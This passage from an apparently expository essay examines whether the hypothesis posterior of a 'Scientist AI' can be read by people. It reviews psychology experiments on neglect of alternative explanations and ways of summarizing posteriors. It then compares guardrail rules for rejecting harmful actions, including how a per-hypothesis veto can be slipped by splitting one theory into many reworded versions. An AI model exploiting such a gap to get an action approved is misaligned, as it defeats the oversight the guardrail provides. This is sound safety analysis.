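If the commenter is right that a small ensemble does nearly as well, the AI would be easier to understand, because a person could read five theories in an hour. But a small ensemble would be worse at detecting rare dangers. In the earlier example, where 140 hypotheses in the tail produce a 7 percent risk of harm, five hypotheses drawn at random by weight would include none of the 140 about 70 percent of the time.

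### Concentrated weight and shared content

Even if the third premise fails in general, the optimist can argue that it holds for the posteriors a scientist AI would actually have, because their weight may be concentrated. When Letham and colleagues generated data from a known rule list, the posterior became more concentrated around that list as the number of observations grew from 100 to 5,000.

A mixture is easier to understand when one hypothesis has most of the weight. If that hypothesis has 99 percent, the mixture's probability for any event is within one percentage point of the hypothesis's own, so a person who understands the hypothesis understands nearly everything the mixture predicts.

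The exception is a question that takes an unlikely event as given. Suppose the leading hypothesis has 99 percent of the weight and gave some side effect a 0.01 percent chance, while another hypothesis has the remaining 1 percent and gave it a 50 percent chance. If a user asks what to do once the side effect has appeared, the second hypothesis then has about 98 percent of the weight. Some posteriors also don't concentrate even with thousands of cases, as the counts by Tian and colleagues showed.

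The other reason for optimism is that hypotheses may share most of their content. The commenter on LessWrong asked how a system that was cautious about a million models could ever do anything. Skalse answered with the example of a randomly chosen building. Any particular floor plan may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. Many useful questions depend only on such shared features.

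When theories share statements, a person also has less to read, as in the earlier example where 40 short pieces made up a million theories. But the statements that all the theories share can't explain why the theories disagree. To understand a disagreement, a person has to understand how the remaining statements affect the answer.

Sometimes that is easy. Suppose a drug causes harm only if it reaches the brain, binds to a certain receptor and resists being broken down. The theories differ on all three points, and the weights on the two sides of each point are independent. If the three conditions have probabilities of 50, 40 and 35 percent, the risk of harm is

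$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.07$$

This is the same 7 percent that the 140 hypotheses produced, but here a pharmacologist can see where it comes from and what would change it. Proof that the drug reaches the brain would double the risk to 14 percent, and proof that it doesn't would reduce it to zero. Multiplying the three percentages gives the wrong answer if the points are linked, as when most theories in which the drug reaches the brain also have it breaking down quickly.

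## How many hypotheses a person can weigh

The pharmacologist in the last example had three conditions to combine. Psychologists have tested people on a smaller problem, making a single prediction that depends on two possibilities. Most people base the prediction on the more likely possibility alone, even when they have just said they aren't sure which is right.

### Predicting from two possibilities

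In 1991 the psychologist John Anderson proposed that people make predictions by averaging, much as a Bayesian mixture does. If a passing car could be a Nissan or a Hyundai, they would estimate its fuel economy by averaging the figures for the two makes, weighted by how likely each make is.

Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross tested this idea in 1994. They showed people sets of colored shapes, each said to be drawn by a different child, and then described a new drawing by one feature, such as its shape. People named the child who had most likely drawn it and predicted another feature, such as its color. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) describes a case where a child called Bob had drawn three of the five triangles. Nearly everyone thought a new triangle was probably Bob's, with about 60 percent confidence, but then predicted its color from Bob's drawings alone.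 Changing the less likely child's drawings made no difference to the predictions.

Later experiments used displays in which averaging leads to a different answer. In one from Murphy, Chen and Ross, in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, Federico has drawn seven squares, four striped and three black, and Cyrus has drawn four, all black. A new square is probably Federico's, and someone who looks only at his drawings will predict stripes. But the average over both children is

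$$P(\text{black}) = \frac{7}{11} \times \frac{3}{7} + \frac{4}{11} \times 1 = \frac{7}{11} \approx 0.64$$

so black is the better guess. In an early study with displays like this, people gave the averaged answer only 30 percent of the time. Seven of the 47 participants gave it consistently, while 22 consistently relied on one child.

Some of the answers that looked like averaging were probably accidental. In a control experiment, Murphy and Ross's group removed the critical colors and shapes from the second child's drawings, so that averaging no longer favored the rarer feature. People still chose that feature 12 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent in the normal version. The group estimates that only about a quarter of answers combine both children's drawings.

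The same neglect appears in stories about everyday life. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (Chen, Ross and Murphy, 2014) describes a story about a stranger who is probably a real estate agent, but who might be a cable repair worker in one version and a burglar in another. People estimated how likely he was to pay attention to the sturdiness of the doors. A burglar would care much more about the doors than a cable worker, but in most conditions people ignored the less likely possibility. In *Category-based predictions*, Ross and Murphy found that people relied on one category even when the experimenters emphasized the uncertainty. If users of a scientist AI reasoned this way, they would overlook a danger that only a less likely theory predicts.

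### What makes people consider both

The share of averaged answers rose from 34 to 69 percent when people wrote down a probability for every child instead of naming the likeliest child and rating only that one. Murphy and Ross had earlier found an even larger effect in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, with 87 percent of answers using both children.

Telling people the probabilities didn't help. When the question stated that a figure was 67 percent likely to be Jordan's and 33 percent likely to be Adam's, people averaged over the two possibilities in 32 percent of answers, compared with 47 percent in the ordinary version. Each group had only 15 people, so the drop may be due to chance, but a pilot study found no improvement either. Printing a weight beside each theory may therefore do little to make users take the less likely ones into account.

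When two children were equally likely to have made a drawing, 48 percent of answers used both, almost the same as when one child was likelier. If one child's drawings were above the other's on the page, 14 of 16 people favored the child at the top. Given the two equally good explanations from earlier, one putting the chance of harm at 90 percent and the other at 1 percent, a person with this habit might report whichever figure came first.

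People can also base a prediction on a possibility just because someone mentioned it. When Murphy and colleagues asked about the less likely child before asking for a prediction, the share of predictions that fit only that child rose from 7 to 57 percent. Some questions named a child who had drawn nothing like the new figure. People rated the chance that this child had drawn it at 2 percent on average, but 54 percent of their predictions then came from that child's drawings. Murphy and colleagues had warned participants that a question about a child was not a hint. About half the participants always made this mistake, and most of the others never did.

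These are small experiments, mostly with students, and another laboratory has reported very different results. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Papadopoulos, Hayes and Newell in which 98 percent of predictions drew on all the relevant drawings. Participants seemed to ignore who had drawn what and count the figures that matched. In the squares example, counting gives seven black and four striped, which is the averaged answer. Murphy and colleagues couldn't explain the difference between the laboratories, but the 2011 result suggests that people may average more easily when they can count cases, as in a display of sampled outcomes, than when they have to combine weights.

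Picking one possibility isn't always a mistake. In *Feature inference with uncertain categorization*, Konovalova and Le Mens (2018) had people predict the level of one invented hormone from the level of another, in an animal that could be a mouse or a rat. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari*, people gave a level typical of mice or one typical of rats, and nothing in between, choosing each about as often as that animal was likely. Someone who answered this way about the virus whose contagious period was either 10 or 30 days would at least name a period that one of the theories supports, unlike the average of 20. The answers from a group of such people might even match the probabilities of the two theories, although no single person's answer would.

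### Choosing between explanations

A scientist AI's hypotheses are explanations rather than categories, so the experiments by Johnson and colleagues are closer to its case. The researchers told participants about a lake that had lost two species, sculpin fish and crayfish. One kind of snail could explain both losses, or two other kinds could each explain one. Most participants thought the single kind was more likely, in line with people's tendency to prefer explanations with fewer causes. Participants then estimated the chance that the lake also had a growth of bacteria, which happened either "occasionally" or "usually" under each explanation.

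The experiment had four versions. People first chose between the explanations, and in the second version they gave them probabilities, which averaged 66 and 34 percent. In the third version, which had one snail on each side, the experimenters stated the probabilities, about 65 and 35 percent. In the fourth, they also said that "occasionally" meant about 20 percent of the time and "usually" about 80. The table gives the average estimates, in percent, from people who rated the first explanation at least as likely as the second.

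| Version | "Occasionally" under both | "Usually" under the likelier one only | "Usually" under the less likely one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose an explanation | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| People rate both explanations | 60 | 71 | 59 |
| Experimenters state the weights | 66 | 71 | 61 |
| Experimenters state every number | 34 | 65 | 48 |
| Correct answer for the last version | 20 | 59 | 41 |

In the first three versions, the values in the last column are no higher than those in the first, so the less likely explanation had no visible influence. Johnson, Merchant and Keil report the same pattern across eight studies in *Belief digitization*. When people had every number, they did use the less likely explanation, but it raised their estimates by 14 points when it should have raised them by 21.

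This is encouraging for Scientist AI, which could supply all the numbers. But two explanations require only four numbers, a weight and a prediction for each, while the earlier posterior of 1,610 hypotheses would require 3,220.

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010) report in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* that neglect also depends on the direction of reasoning. Their participants included 265 mental health practitioners. Some judged how likely a patient with depression was to be lethargic, and others judged how likely a lethargic patient was to be depressed. The next day they answered again, assuming the patient had no other condition that could cause lethargy.

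Ruling out other causes of lethargy should make lethargy less likely in a depressed patient and depression more likely in a lethargic one. On a 10-point scale, the practitioners' likelihood ratings for depression rose from 5.9 to 6.7, but their ratings for lethargy barely changed, from 6.9 to 6.8. They had taken other causes into account when they reasoned from lethargy to depression, but not when they predicted lethargy from depression.

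People who use a scientist AI will mostly want predictions, and people neglect alternative hypotheses more when they make predictions. It might help to have them first judge how well the evidence supports each theory, much as writing down all the probabilities helped in the drawing experiments. Even then, they may need prompting to consider the alternatives. When Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2016) let people look up the quantities in Bayes's rule for a diagnostic problem, most didn't look for information about the alternative hypothesis unprompted.

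### Averaging too much

People are more likely to consider more than one possibility when they have to make a decision, but they don't always do it when they should. In one of Chen and colleagues' stories, a professor has room for one career book and can't remember which student she is meeting. The student is 65 percent likely to be a science major and otherwise a business major. The Smith book is useful to 65 percent of science majors but only 3 percent of business majors, while the Jones book is useful to 41 percent of science majors and 78 percent of business majors. Averaged over both majors, the Jones book has a 54 percent chance of being useful and the Smith book has a 43 percent chance.

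In stories like this, people picked the better option 56 percent of the time. When the student was 95 percent likely to be a science major, Smith became the better choice, with a 62 percent chance compared with 43 percent for Jones. But people still chose options like Jones 24 percent of the time. Two follow-up experiments added a third option that was best only for the less likely category, and people almost never chose it. They chose the option that did fairly well in both categories 70 percent of the time when it was best and 34 percent of the time when it wasn't.

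Chen and colleagues suspect that some people take a simple average and ignore the weights. With equal weights, Jones would look better than Smith no matter how unlikely the student was to study business. A person who read a posterior this way would give a theory with 0.05 percent of the weight as much influence as one with 2 percent. So users can ignore less likely theories when they make predictions, but overrate them when they compare options in a table.

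The layout of the table also affected people's choices. In the follow-up experiments, people chose the middling option more often when the table was organized by major than when it was organized by book, whether or not that option was the best choice. A list of theories, each with its own predictions, resembles the layout by major. When one theory has nearly all the weight, it may be safer to list the possible actions, each with its outcome under every theory, which resembles the layout by book.

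### How much fits in mind

Anyone can easily hold two possibilities in memory, so limited capacity can't easily explain these results. With more possibilities, memory capacity becomes a separate problem. Chen and colleagues cite a model by Dougherty and colleagues in which working memory limits how many hypotheses a person generates and compares. The limits in that model are two and four hypotheses.

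People also tend to overrate whichever hypothesis they are thinking about. When Murphy and colleagues asked about the more likely child, people gave an average probability of 81 percent, and for the less likely child they gave 54 percent. These should add up to at most 100 percent, but they add up to 135. Psychologists call this *subadditivity*. In *Probability judgment and subadditivity* (2003), Dougherty and Hunter studied the roles that working memory, time pressure and the strength of the alternatives play in it. Someone who rated ten theories one at a time while reading them could easily assign probabilities that add up to far more than 100 percent.

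Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many interacting variables people can handle by having them interpret graphs. Two variables interact if the effect of one depends on the other, as when a drug helps only younger patients. In a three-way interaction, that difference between younger and older patients depends on a third variable, such as the dose. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way interactions. They were academics used to this kind of data, according to the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005).

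This limit applies to variables that a person must consider together. It doesn't apply directly to averaging, because someone with a pencil can work through the hypotheses one by one and keep a running total. It is more likely to matter when the theories in a posterior disagree on several linked points. A simple rule can make even several linked conditions easy to follow. For example, anyone can understand a rule that a drug is harmful only if five conditions all hold. Without such a rule, people may simplify the problem. The University of Queensland (2005) quotes Halford as warning that an overloaded worker may use a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision, especially in unusual circumstances.

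### Seeing how a model works

A mixture prediction is a weighted sum, like the prediction of a linear regression. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Some people saw a model with two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others saw one with eight. Some could see the weight on each feature, while others saw only the prediction. The predictions were the same in every case.

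People who saw two features and their weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other people did, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

Visible weights also made people worse at catching serious mistakes. In the first experiment, the last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. People who could see the weights corrected these prices less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In another experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual layouts, and the difference nearly disappeared. People who could see the weights also corrected mistakes better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

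In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating the prices. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might cope with more. But the earlier list of hypotheses behind a 7 percent risk had 140 entries, and a user who concentrated on checking them might miss something odd about the case.

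Simpler explanations seem to help people predict what a model will do. In an experiment reported in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people performed best with the simplest explanation method, ridge regression, which is also a weighted sum.

A model's simplicity is harder to define. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) distinguishes between the number of lines in a set of rules, the number of terms per line and the number of new concepts. Naming a recurring combination of conditions shortens the rules but gives the reader one more concept to learn. Similarly, a hypothesis that cites a paper instead of spelling out its contents is shorter, but the reader has to learn what the paper says.

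### Timing the reader

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measure readability directly. They show people a model and a case, and time how long it takes them to work out the model's prediction. The prior for model $M$ is

$$P(M) \propto \text{average over cases } x \text{ of } \big(T_{\max} - T(M,x)\big)$$

where $T(M,x)$ is the average time for case $x$ and $T_{\max}$ is a cap. Cases that take longer than the cap count as zero.

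If the cap is 60 seconds, a model that takes 20 seconds scores 40 and one that takes 50 seconds scores 10, so the first has four times the prior. In Scientist AI's prior, a difference of only two bits in length would have the same effect. With plenty of data, a slightly better fit would easily outweigh a fourfold difference in prior. Lage and colleagues avoid this by treating all models above a chosen accuracy as equally good fits and choosing among them by reading time.

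Lage and colleagues tried the method with machine learning researchers as readers and decision trees as models. Because timing people is expensive, they used a statistical procedure to choose which trees to test, and reading times fell as the search went on. The search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for mushroom data, and one with the fewest features for census data. They conclude that no single measure of simplicity works everywhere, and they cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees. Counting bits, as Scientist AI's prior does, may therefore be a poor guide to what people find easy in some fields.

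A timed prior could make each hypothesis easier to read, but it wouldn't do the same for the average.

### What nobody has tested

Nobody appears to have tested people on a posterior over thousands of written theories. Most of these experiments gave individuals a few minutes to weigh a handful of possibilities, and many participants were students or online workers. Users of a scientist AI could have months, colleagues, and software to do the averaging.

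Expertise alone may not be enough, since the mental health practitioners neglected alternatives and the academics struggled with four variables. But both groups worked without a team or tools. A team may need only one member who remembers the less likely theory. If each of five people independently had a 25 percent chance of remembering it, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one did. In practice, people with the same training may overlook the same theory, and a team may not listen to the member who raises it.

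A better test would use the people who will rely on the system. Lage and colleagues recommend this for readable models generally, because results from online workers varied too much to be useful, while longer sessions with a few researchers gave more consistent results. Specialists could spend several weeks with posteriors of 20, 200 and 2,000 theories, using any software they liked, and then answer the four questions about what each posterior implies and why. If their scores didn't fall as the number of theories grew, the limits in these small experiments would matter much less.

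## Showing people some of the hypotheses

Few users will have several weeks to study a posterior, so a scientist AI with thousands of theories would have to choose a few to show them. The example with 1,610 hypotheses is a useful test of how to choose because we know the right answer. The ten leading hypotheses each have 2 percent of the weight and predict no harm. The other 1,600 each have 0.05 percent, and 140 of them predict that harm is certain, which makes the total risk 7 percent.

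### The heaviest hypotheses

The shortest summary is the single most probable theory. In the example, ten theories tie for first place, and a user who reads one or all of them concludes that the action is safe, although the ten together hold only 20 percent of the weight. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warn in their tutorial *Bayesian Model Averaging* that analysts who select one model and ignore the rest become overconfident and make riskier decisions than they realize.

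A top ten also has an arbitrary length, since ten theories might hold 99 percent of one posterior and almost none of another. With *Occam's window*, the number of theories kept depends on their weights. *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models* (Madigan and Raftery, 1991) drops every model less than a twentieth as probable as the best one, and any model that contains a simpler, more probable model, then averages over the rest. Madigan and Raftery chose the ratio of 20 by analogy with the 5 percent cutoff in significance tests, and note that other statisticians would use anything from 10 to 1,000, depending on the field.

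At the time, analysts of this kind of data usually ran a series of tests to choose one model, then ignored the possibility that it was wrong. Averaging over all the models would have fixed this, but there were usually far too many. Madigan and Raftery argue that the window is more than a shortcut, because scientists discard theories that predict far worse than the best available one, and an average that includes such theories misrepresents what scientists are unsure about. They call the window "an exact solution based on the way science works", while admitting that the discarded models may together hold much of the weight. Six years later, in *Bayesian model averaging for linear regression models*, Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting (1997) described it more modestly as an "ad hoc procedure".

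The window works well when a few models predict much better than the rest and the user wants to know what those models have in common. One of Madigan and Raftery's examples covers six risk factors for heart disease in 1,841 men. Four causal models are left, with 52, 40, 5 and 4 percent of the remaining weight (rounded). A doctor could read all four in a few minutes. The top two share most of their arrows and differ mainly in how strenuous work affects the proteins in a man's blood.

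The same data show how much can depend on the cutoff. The two least probable causal models listed have no link between smoking and blood pressure, so a reader sees a 9 percent chance that the link is absent. Madigan and Raftery then repeated the search with a related class of models whose links have no direction. Two models met the cutoff, and both include the link. A model identical to the best one except for that link just missed the cutoff, so a reader of the second list would see no sign that the link might be absent.

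In the example with 1,610 hypotheses, the cutoff is 2 percent divided by 20, or 0.1 percent. The entire tail falls below it, so the 7 percent risk becomes zero. Raising the ratio from 20 to 50 would bring back the entire tail and leave the user with 1,610 theories to read. No ratio gives a short list that includes the danger. The rule about simpler models could also remove the 140 theories behind the risk, whatever the ratio. If each of them is a leading theory plus one extra chemical reaction, it contains a simpler theory that is more probable.

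The argument from scientific practice is weaker for a scientist AI than for Madigan and Raftery's data. They gave every model in their examples the same prior, so a low weight meant that a model had predicted the data poorly. Scientist AI's prior penalizes length, so a theory a little over five bits longer than the best one ends up 40 times less probable even if it fits the data exactly as well. And even if scientists may reasonably ignore each of the 140 theories, there is a 7 percent probability that one of them is right, which is more than three times the probability of any leading theory.

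### Random draws

Instead of ranking the hypotheses, the system could draw them at random, each with a probability equal to its weight. Twenty draws from the example would include about four leading hypotheses and 16 from the tail on average. The probability that at least one of them predicts harm is

$$1 - 0.93^{20} \approx 0.77$$

This is much better than a top ten, which never includes a harmful hypothesis. But users would see different things: about 23 percent would see no harmful hypothesis, 35 percent would see one, 25 percent would see two, and the rest would see three or more. Someone who took the share of harmful draws as the risk could estimate anything from zero to 15 percent or higher. A user would need 42 draws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful hypothesis.

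Random draws also don't depend on how finely the system divides its theories. If the 140 were rewordings of one theory, that theory would still turn up in 7 percent of draws. A top-ten list would put it first if it were a single entry, but would leave it out if it were split into 140.

People seem to learn well from samples. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested 288 online workers on invented measurements of chemicals in vials of seawater. A third saw error bars, a third saw violin plots, which are wider where values are more common, and a third saw an animation that showed one possible outcome every 0.4 seconds. The participants estimated how often chemical B would exceed the other chemicals. The table gives their average error in percentage points.

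| Question | Correct answer | Animated draws | Violin plots | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above A, much overlap | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| B above A, less overlap | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| B above A, little overlap | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| B above A, the two closely correlated | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| B above both A and C | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

When measurements varied widely, people who watched the animation misjudged the average of a single chemical by 9.6 units, compared with 2.1 for people who saw error bars, which mark the average directly. Hullman and colleagues note that plotting the difference between A and B would have made the comparison much easier, but they left this out because it comes close to giving the answer. A scientist AI gives the answer anyway, so its users would need draws mainly to understand where the number came from.

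The fourth row of the table matters most for a mixture, because separate error bars can't show that two quantities move together. The two patients from the earlier drug example are independent under each hypothesis but not in the mixture. If each frame showed one possible outcome for both patients, their outcomes would match in about 82 of 100 frames, so a viewer could see the connection without knowing any formula.

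These frames show outcomes, though, not the theories behind them. If all 1,610 hypotheses gave a 7 percent chance of harm, the animation would look the same as it does when 140 give a 100 percent chance and the rest give zero. To tell these cases apart, the user would have to read the hypothesis behind each frame. Hullman's participants typically saw 89 frames per question, which takes about 36 seconds, while reading 89 theories at ten minutes each would take nearly 15 hours.

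Hurricane forecasts offer a more realistic test, since people use them to decide whether to evacuate. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a cone that widens with time because the storm's path becomes less certain. Forecasters could instead draw a sample of possible tracks. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) reports that people often think the widening cone means the storm will grow. In an earlier study by Ruginski and others, people who saw cones expected more damage at a later point on the storm's central path than at an earlier one, while people who saw tracks expected the opposite.

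Tracks can also mislead people. Padilla and colleagues found that people who judge the danger at a single location may give too much weight to individual tracks. A town on one of the tracks is in hardly more danger than a town between two of them, because another sample would have had tracks in different places. Users of a scientist AI could similarly give too much weight to the one alarming theory in a sample of twenty, especially since people tend to overrate whichever hypothesis they are considering.

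### Hypotheses chosen because they predict harm

If a user wants to know why an action might be dangerous, the system can draw hypotheses on the assumption that harm occurred, as Bengio proposes, instead of drawing a representative sample. In the example, every draw would then be one of the 140. He compares this to how someone about to act may suddenly think of a plausible disaster and hesitate.

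Each sampled theory gives the user a readable reason for alarm. If the 140 theories all predict harm because of the same chemical reaction, a pharmacologist would probably notice the shared reaction after spending half an hour reading three of them.

But these draws don't show how large the risk is. Suppose only one of the 1,610 hypotheses predicted harm, so that the risk was 0.05 percent. Every draw would then be that hypothesis, and it would look just as alarming as one of the 140. The system therefore has to show the total risk next to the draws. Even then users may overreact, since merely being asked about an unlikely possibility strongly influenced people in the experiments with children's drawings.

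The system could also sample hypotheses on the assumption that the action proves safe. A user could then read three theories of each kind and look for what separates them, such as whether the drug reaches the brain. This would take about an hour and would help the user understand why the risk is 7 percent and not 70, which a list of harmful theories alone doesn't explain.

### What a short list can establish

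One readable hypothesis is enough to support the claim that some plausible theory predicts harm. The user can read it to confirm that it predicts harm, then judge its plausibility by comparing its length and fit to the data with those of a leading theory. In the example, this would show that the harmful theory is 40 times less probable than the leading one. The user doesn't have to look at the other 1,608 hypotheses, because the total used to rescale the weights cancels out of the comparison.

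A short list cannot show the opposite, that no plausible theory predicts harm. Suppose the action were safe under all 1,610 hypotheses. A user who read the ten leading ones would know only that the risk was at most 80 percent, because the unread hypotheses hold that much of the weight. To be certain that the risk was below 1 percent, the user would have to read more than 1,590 hypotheses, which would take about 265 hours. Random draws require less reading but leave some doubt. If 299 draws in a row predicted no harm, the user could be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 percent. Reading them would take about 50 hours, though software could check the predictions much faster.

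These calculations assume that the system has found all the plausible hypotheses. Bengio considers missing some the most serious danger, because drawing more hypotheses from the system won't reveal a theory that it wrongly gives almost no weight. Wrongly including a bad theory worries him less, since it would mostly make the system too cautious. In their 2025 research plan, Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and only an altimeter. Someone could make good guesses about where to look, but couldn't be sure of finding every mountain without visiting every spot on the map.

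Bengio's 2024 post mentions a possible way around this, which his collaborator David Dalrymple planned to explore. A neural network would construct a mathematical proof that no hypothesis both predicts harm and has enough weight to matter. One way to do this is *branch and bound*, which divides the hypotheses into groups and calculates an upper limit for each. If a group's limit is low enough, the proof can rule out the whole group; otherwise, the method divides the group further. A program could check the finished proof, but users would probably have to trust it without reading it, as mathematicians do with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026.

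So the system can give a person a reason for rejecting an action, but an approval depends on a search that the person can't inspect by reading a few theories. This suits a cautious guardrail, as long as the rule for rejecting actions catches the dangerous ones.

### Rules for one hypothesis and rules for the total

The veto in Bengio's 2024 post is a *per-hypothesis rule*, which rejects an action $a$ if

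$$\max_H \; P(H \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid H, a) > t$$

A *total-risk rule* adds up the same products over all the hypotheses, which gives the mixture prediction:

$$\sum_H \; P(H \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid H, a) > t$$

With a threshold $t$ of 0.1 percent, the per-hypothesis rule still misses the 140 harmful hypotheses, whose products are only 0.05 percent each. The system rejects the action under the total-risk rule, because 7 percent is 70 times the threshold. Even if all 1,600 hypotheses in the tail predicted certain harm, which would make the mixture prediction 80 percent, the per-hypothesis rule would allow the action.

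A sum of such products is never smaller than its largest term, so with the same threshold, the total-risk rule rejects everything the per-hypothesis rule rejects, and often more.

The per-hypothesis rule also depends on wording. Suppose a theory with 7 percent of the weight predicts that an action is certain to cause harm. Its weight times the probability of harm is 7 percent, so the system rejects the action. Now suppose the theory consists of seven statements, and the system stores two equally short wordings of each. The theory then appears in $2^7 = 128$ versions, each with about 0.055 percent of the weight. The system now approves the action, although its beliefs about the world haven't changed and the products still add up to 7 percent.

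A lower threshold would include the 128 versions, but a few more statements with alternative wordings would push each version below that threshold too. Merging the versions would work if the system could recognize them as one theory, but it wouldn't help if the 140 hypotheses were different theories that happened to agree about the harm.

Under the per-hypothesis rule, every rejection comes with a theory the user can read. But a system that uses the total-risk rule can also provide such theories by sampling hypotheses on the assumption that harm occurs. It can base its decision on all the hypotheses and use a few of them to explain the decision.

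Later versions of Scientist AI have moved toward using the total probability across theories. In the 2025 plan, the guardrail combines the theories about the world but stays strict about what a safety rule means, because it estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of the rule. Suppose a rule has three equally plausible interpretations, and an output has a 4 percent chance of violating each but never violates more than one at once. The average chance of a violation is 4 percent, but the chance of violating at least one interpretation is 12 percent.

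In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail uses the Predictor's overall probability of harm. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. For example, an answer that raised the probability of harm from 1 to 7 percent would multiply the odds by about 7.5. This comparison assumes that withholding the answer is the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs a separate analysis when it isn't.

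### Bounds on the risk under the true theory

Neither of these rules limits the risk under the true theory. In the example, that risk is either zero or 100 percent, and the 7 percent reflects only uncertainty about which. A total-risk rule with a threshold of 10 percent would approve the action even if one of the 140 were true. In their 2024 paper on preventing harm, Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a number very likely to be at least as high as the true theory's estimate of harm.

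The result about the theory with the largest product of weight and harm requires independent observations from a fixed source. An AI that acts in the world and learns from the consequences won't have such data, but two further bounds hold without that assumption. Both require the true theory, $H^*$, to be in the set with a prior above zero. Both also rely on the fact that the true theory's weight is unlikely to fall far below its prior, however much data arrives. For any small probability $\delta$, there is at least a $1-\delta$ chance that the weight never drops below $\delta$ times the prior.

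This leads directly to the weaker bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid H^*, a) \;\le\; \frac{\max_H P(H \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid H, a)}{\delta\,P(H^*)}$$

The numerator is the quantity in the per-hypothesis rule, so the bound shows what threshold that rule would need. Suppose the true theory has a prior of one in a million, and the designers want 95 percent confidence that the true risk is at most 1 percent. The threshold must be $0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.000001$, or one in two billion. A threshold of 0.1 percent is two million times too high to give that guarantee. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may often exceed 100 percent, in which case it is useless.

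The stronger bound uses a set of credible theories. The system ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. It then takes the highest estimate of harm among those it kept. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, there is at least a $1-\delta$ chance that this estimate is never below the true theory's estimate.

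In the example, an $\alpha$ of 1 percent keeps only the ten leading hypotheses and gives a risk of zero, as Occam's window does. But the theorem supports this choice at 95 percent confidence only if the true theory had a prior above 20 percent. If its prior was one in a million, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.000005 percent. The set then includes all 1,610 hypotheses, and the highest estimate of harm among them is 100 percent.

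The system would reject the action, which seems right for a 7 percent risk of serious harm. However, it would also reject an action that only one of the 1,610 hypotheses predicted would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as their first open problem, because some simple theory that fits the data may predict harm from almost any action.

They also tested the rules in a small simulation. An agent chooses one of ten actions at each of up to 25 steps and tries to earn high rewards, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the episode. There are 1,024 possible descriptions of how the rewards work, and the agent learns which are plausible. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

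With $\alpha$ close to 1, only the most probable theories counted. The guardrail rarely rejected an action, and the agent often died. When an action had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, guardrails with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the danger. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward. Intermediate values performed about as well as the total-risk rule, sometimes slightly better or worse.

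The total-risk rule prevented all deaths when its threshold was low but allowed many when it was high, because small risks add up over an episode. For example, 25 actions that each carry a 10 percent chance of an explosion would kill the agent about 93 percent of the time. The simulation is too simple to settle which rule would work best in a real system, since the true theory was always among the 1,024 and the computer could check them all. But it does suggest that relying on the few most probable theories is dangerous even when the set is small.

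Another open problem on the list is that a complete theory of the data will generally be too large for these calculations. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories about what could go wrong that people tell before taking a risk. In the example, such a story might be one sentence about the chemical reaction that all 140 harmful theories include.

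## Describing the posterior by its common features

Instead of selecting a few hypotheses, as Occam's window and random draws do, a summary can describe what the hypotheses have in common. A *feature* is anything that each hypothesis either has or lacks, such as an arrow from smoking to blood pressure. Its probability is the total weight of the hypotheses that have it:

$$P(F \mid D) = \sum_{H \text{ has } F} P(H \mid D)$$

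If only the 140 harmful hypotheses include a certain chemical reaction, the reaction has a probability of 7 percent. As with random draws, this result doesn't depend on how finely the system divides its theories.

A list of feature probabilities can also be much shorter than the posterior. For the earlier posterior spread over nine billion graphs, the list has only 210 numbers, one for each possible arrow. *Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC* (2012) describes how to compute all the arrow probabilities exactly, in time proportional to $d\,2^d$ for $d$ variables. For ten variables, that is about 10,000 steps, far fewer than the number of graphs.

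The list doesn't show which features occur together, however, and this omission causes most of the problems with such summaries.

### The median probability model

In *Optimal predictive model selection*, Barbieri and Berger (2004) use feature probabilities to choose a single linear model, which predicts a quantity by adding up the effects of chosen variables. Their *median probability model* consists of the variables that each have at least a 50 percent probability of belonging in the model.

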